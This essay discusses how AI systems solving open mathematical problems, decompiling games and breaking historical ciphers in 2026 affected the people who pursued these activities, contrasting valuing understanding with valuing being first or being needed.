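Mathematicians have had only months to adjust. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October the company released results on 372 more open problems. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer say 63% of these were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases, and guess that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. One of the results was on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) thought it would have earned a human "an instant Fields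 Medal".

In the week of the Navier–Stokes result, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

Their argument depends on how mathematicians used to solve famous problems. These were so hard that nobody could solve one without a new idea, so a solution was a reliable sign that someone had understood something. Other mathematicians then spent years giving talks about the idea and simplifying it, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to build their skills. The medallists fear that if a company produces the solution in an afternoon, mathematicians will have the answer without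 the years of work that made it useful to them.

Tao had raised the same problem in July, in a talk described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He said mathematicians used to rely on their results alone to show the value of their work, which worked "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process". A computer can check a 100,000-line proof that nobody understands, not even the person who asked for it.

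Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he starts with a story that supports the other side. When he was about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the difference between two cubes is never a cube. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those, and so on:

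| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
| Differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Differences again | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| And again | 6 | 6 | | | |

He noticed that the last row is constant, and that the same happens with higher powers, where the constant for nth powers is 1 × 2 × … × n. Noticing this didn't prove the theorem, but when he studied the subject in class years later, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

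Gowers rejects the idea that understanding is the goal for every mathematician. He thinks mathematicians lie along a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

The medallists and Gowers disagree about which values are terminal. If a machine solved a problem and explained the solution beautifully, a person who wants understanding would get nearly everything they hoped for, but the explanation would only partly make up for the loss to someone who had wanted to solve it themselves.

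Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no individual can absorb. He writes that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, that is itself a discovery and no cause for grief.

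He compares the change to the problem of finding longitude at sea, which occupied great minds until clocks and then satellites made it trivial, and he says nobody mourns the loss. But sailors wanted longitude to avoid hitting rocks, so any method that gave their position gave them all they wanted. The comparison works for an engineer who only needs a theorem to be true, but it assumes what is in dispute when applied to Gowers, who wanted to do the finding himself.

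### What mathematicians valued before AI

The medallists present understanding as what mathematicians always wanted, but the record is more mixed. M. Levent Doğan, whose response appears beside Timothy Nguyen's, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have always counted papers and journals competed for theorems. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. The computational biologist Lior Pachter goes further in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026) and argues that a community whose real goal was understanding would have taken better care of its students and their ideas.

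David Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, gives a small example in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He thought of his best theorem just before his last conference talk and mentioned it on the final slide, but never wrote out a proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would. He now thinks his announcement ensured that nobody would, because he had already taken the credit. If so, the prospect of understanding the theorem wasn't enough to get anyone to work out the proof, at least in a profession that gave them no reward for it.

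The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) also addresses credit. A working group published it in June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The group names five values: proofs give both certainty and understanding; results belong to particular people who take credit and responsibility for them; anyone can in principle check an argument; mathematicians share standards of depth and difficulty; and their work develops people's judgement as well as producing theorems. The group asks mathematicians to give credit only to humans, not to automated systems.

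Michael Harris, who helped write it, nonetheless calls human understanding the "primary goal" of mathematics in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). People can want understanding most and still want credit. A machine, like anyone else, can take the credit by proving a theorem first, but it can't understand the proof on a mathematician's behalf, just as a robot can't fast for someone else.

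The reactions to the October release suggest that many mathematicians loved solving problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams writes that the end goal must be human understanding, but also that the end of an era "feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems". Henry Wilton complains about the loss of a shared resource, the open problems that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, which gave them long-term goals and a way to measure progress.

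Frank Calegari, a number theorist, thinks mathematicians should not be sad. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (Calegari, 2026), he says that solving every problem in his own area would no more finish number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry. Since he was fifteen he has wanted to know what this number is:

1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + 1/4³ + … ≈ 1.202

Roger Apéry proved that the number ζ(3) can't be written as a fraction. Calegari says the proof has inspired him for over thirty years because it hints at a deeper story, rather than because of its conclusion. On this view, new solutions give people new things to be curious about. Yudkowsky similarly expects the space of possible fun to expand.

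Calegari also supplies the best evidence against his own optimism. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. By 1983 he declared it complete, though one gap took another two decades to close. Interest in the subject then cooled, even though no machine had taken over the work. Good questions remained, including why the largest of the exceptional groups, the Monster, exists at all, but the famous problem had been solved, and most people turned to something else. It seems that many mathematicians needed a great unsolved problem that others cared about, as well as something left to understand.

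Some of them now want to change what earns credit. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities reward new "motivated explanations" as they have rewarded proofs. For its 2027 conference, the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but requires a video in which one of them explains the work (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). A person who had an AI write the whole paper would still have to understand it well enough to talk about it.

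Such rules protect understanding only while people have to do the explaining. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians who grasped the ideas in all 372 papers could do a great deal with them, which is a reason to keep human understanding central "unless, of course, you're happy to outsource" that too. If AI also became better than people at explaining and using ideas, nobody else would need mathematicians to understand anything. Mathematicians could still enjoy understanding, just as people still enjoy chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But they might lose their salaries, because few people will pay to watch them read proofs.

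### Rebuilt games and broken ciphers

Decompilation is a hobby in which people reconstruct the source code of a finished video game. In the strictest form, the new code has to produce exactly the same program as the original. A team could spend years on one game. The website decomp.dev listed these projects and showed their progress. On 15 October 2026, its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that the site was closing.

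Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It Too Easy*, quotes Encounter's explanation that the site had turned the work into a kind of game, and that watching the percentage rise was fun "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort". With AI, it had become "a hollow numbers game", in which some people used computing power just to make the figure go up. The percentage had measured effort only because there was no other way to raise it, just as solving a problem was once a measure of insight.

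Encounter blames people's behavior rather than AI itself, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). Volunteers published their unfinished code so that others could help. Outsiders copied it, had an AI finish it, and released the result without contributing anything back. Others rushed out barely working versions of a game while the team was still reconstructing it. Encounter accepts that AI speeds up the work when it is carefully guided.

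A hobby can survive the closing of one site, although McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reports that some decompilation communities have given up altogether. Some people decompile games to find glitches for speed-running, some to recover lost code for archives, and some to run an old game on a new machine. AI gives all of them what they want sooner, but the people who did it for the challenge, or for the company of others doing it, have lost out.

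AI also sped up the breaking of historical ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. It took six hours instead of perhaps several weeks, and Church needed to know "very little" about code-breaking or the period. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that he felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement" at the result.

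Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps a well-known list of unsolved ciphers, checked Church's solution. AI users have solved most of the ciphers on that list since mid-September. A fellow code-breaker told Tomokiyo, "I feel useless." Tomokiyo is excited that the old problems are solved, but has mixed feelings because AI seemed to solve them so easily.

Church and the code-breaker were responding to the same kind of event, but Church wanted to know what the letter said, while the code-breaker, it seems, had wanted to be the person who found out. Historians mostly want what Church wanted. They had left many such letters unread because they had more important problems, so hobbyists with enough patience could do useful work by solving the ciphers as well as enjoy it. They therefore lost more than a crossword solver would, because nobody else needs a crossword solved.

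### Why some pursuits last

These cases suggest that a pursuit survives machines doing it better when people value the activity or the understanding they get from it, and suffers when they value being first, being needed, or working through a limited supply of unsolved puzzles. The difference depends partly on whether a machine's success leaves less for people to do. KataGo can play a million games without spoiling any for the members of a Go club, but once a machine solves a cipher, no person can be the first to solve it.

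| What someone wants | Whether they can still have it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A close game with another person | Yes | Chess and Go clubs |
| To see why something is true | Yes, if someone or something explains it well | Calegari and Apéry's proof |
| To be the best human player | Yes, while people keep separate contests | Chess champions |
| To be the best player of any kind | No | Lee Sedol |
| To solve something nobody has solved | Less often, as the open problems go | Williams, Tomokiyo's friend |
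| To be one of a team that needs them | Only if the team keeps AI out or finds them a role | decomp.dev |

Being first is less fragile than the pattern implies. Chess players still compete to be world champion because everyone agrees to exclude machines, and runners still race each other though cars have been faster for over a century. Excluding machines works for contests, where the point is to compare people, but it works badly for discoveries. Once a machine has proved a theorem, the problem is no longer open. A mathematician who proves it again unaided has done something impressive, but the theorem was already known to be true.

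A limited stock of puzzles isn't always a problem either. There is only one standard Rubik's Cube, and people still enjoy it even though its solution has been in print for over forty years. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad work on problems whose answers the examiners already have. A code-breaker could likewise cover up the solution of a letter on Tomokiyo's list and try to decipher the symbols by hand, which would be one of Suits's voluntary obstacles. The code-breaker would still have absorbing evenings but would lose the sense of helping a historian, which is the kind of loss Lederman thinks people may reasonably grieve.

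Decompilation is the hardest case to square with the idea that pursuits based on understanding survive. Encounter says the communities had always held that decompilation was "primarily for research", and that they loved these games and wanted to know how they worked. If the pattern held, AI should have done them little harm. One answer is that they can still study the games, but the cooperation around that study broke down. Another is that, as with the mathematicians, people's stated reason for a pursuit may not be what kept them at it every evening. Either way, the company of others who need one's help seems to be a separate value, and sorting pursuits only by whether they aim at understanding would miss it.

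Lee's case also fits the pattern poorly, but for a different reason. The pattern puts Go among the activities people value for the playing, yet Lee said he no longer enjoyed the game. Perhaps his enjoyment depended on believing that the strongest professionals were working at the limits of Go, and AlphaGo showed him that they weren't. Others at his level learned the same thing and kept playing, so the result depends on the person even within one pursuit. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik, Sahai and Xue, 2026) makes a related suggestion about mathematics, that AI may have exposed an existing difficulty if mathematicians can't separate the worth of their work from producing results and showing their ability.

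Researchers could test how much being first matters by giving cipher enthusiasts historical letters that are new to them and telling half, truthfully, that an AI had already solved theirs and that the solution was in a sealed envelope. If both groups worked equally long and enjoyed it equally, they must mainly like the solving. If the group with the envelopes soon gave up, they mainly wanted to be first or to be useful. A third group, whose letters a historian had already solved and published, would help show whether it matters that the earlier solver was a machine.

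### What these cases leave untested

The discouraging evidence is much more recent than the encouraging evidence. Chess players have had almost thirty years to get used to computers, while most of the remarks from mathematicians and code-breakers date from within weeks of the shock. Peter Scholze, quoted in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, is already adapting by thinking about his own ideas without using AI. People who write declarations or close websites may also be more upset than most, and those who carried on quietly left no record. But the world never needed chess players' work, so the recovery of chess may be a poor guide to what will happen to mathematicians.

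A larger difficulty is that outdoing people at a task doesn't show that what they do follows a short rule, and none of these machines has made its task simple. KataGo plays well by combining a neural network of millions of learned numbers with a search through a great many possible continuations, a calculation no person could carry out at the board. Gowers describes a similar case in mathematics, where his group in Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how humans do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without any of the group's insights, so one of the main reasons for its work has disappeared, but how people find proofs is still an open question.

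The 200 million accounts on Chess.com are therefore evidence that people can enjoy a game that machines have mastered, but they don't show whether people would enjoy a game reduced to a procedure they could follow themselves. In the *Mixture of Masters* survey, 70% of the chess experts said that style would lose its meaning if chess were completely solved. People often predict their own feelings badly, but smaller games offer some support for this prediction.

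*Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) explains that Victor Allis solved Connect Four in 1988, and that with perfect play the first player wins only by starting in the centre column. Shops still sell the game, probably because few buyers know the solution and the rest of it is much harder to remember than the opening move. An adult can remember the whole method for tic-tac-toe, and most adults have lost interest in it. If a superintelligence could teach people to play perfect chess by a method that short, they might lose interest in chess too. Even then, they would have learned only how to win or draw. An adult who is bored by tic-tac-toe knows how to play it perfectly but may still not know why it was fun at the age of six.
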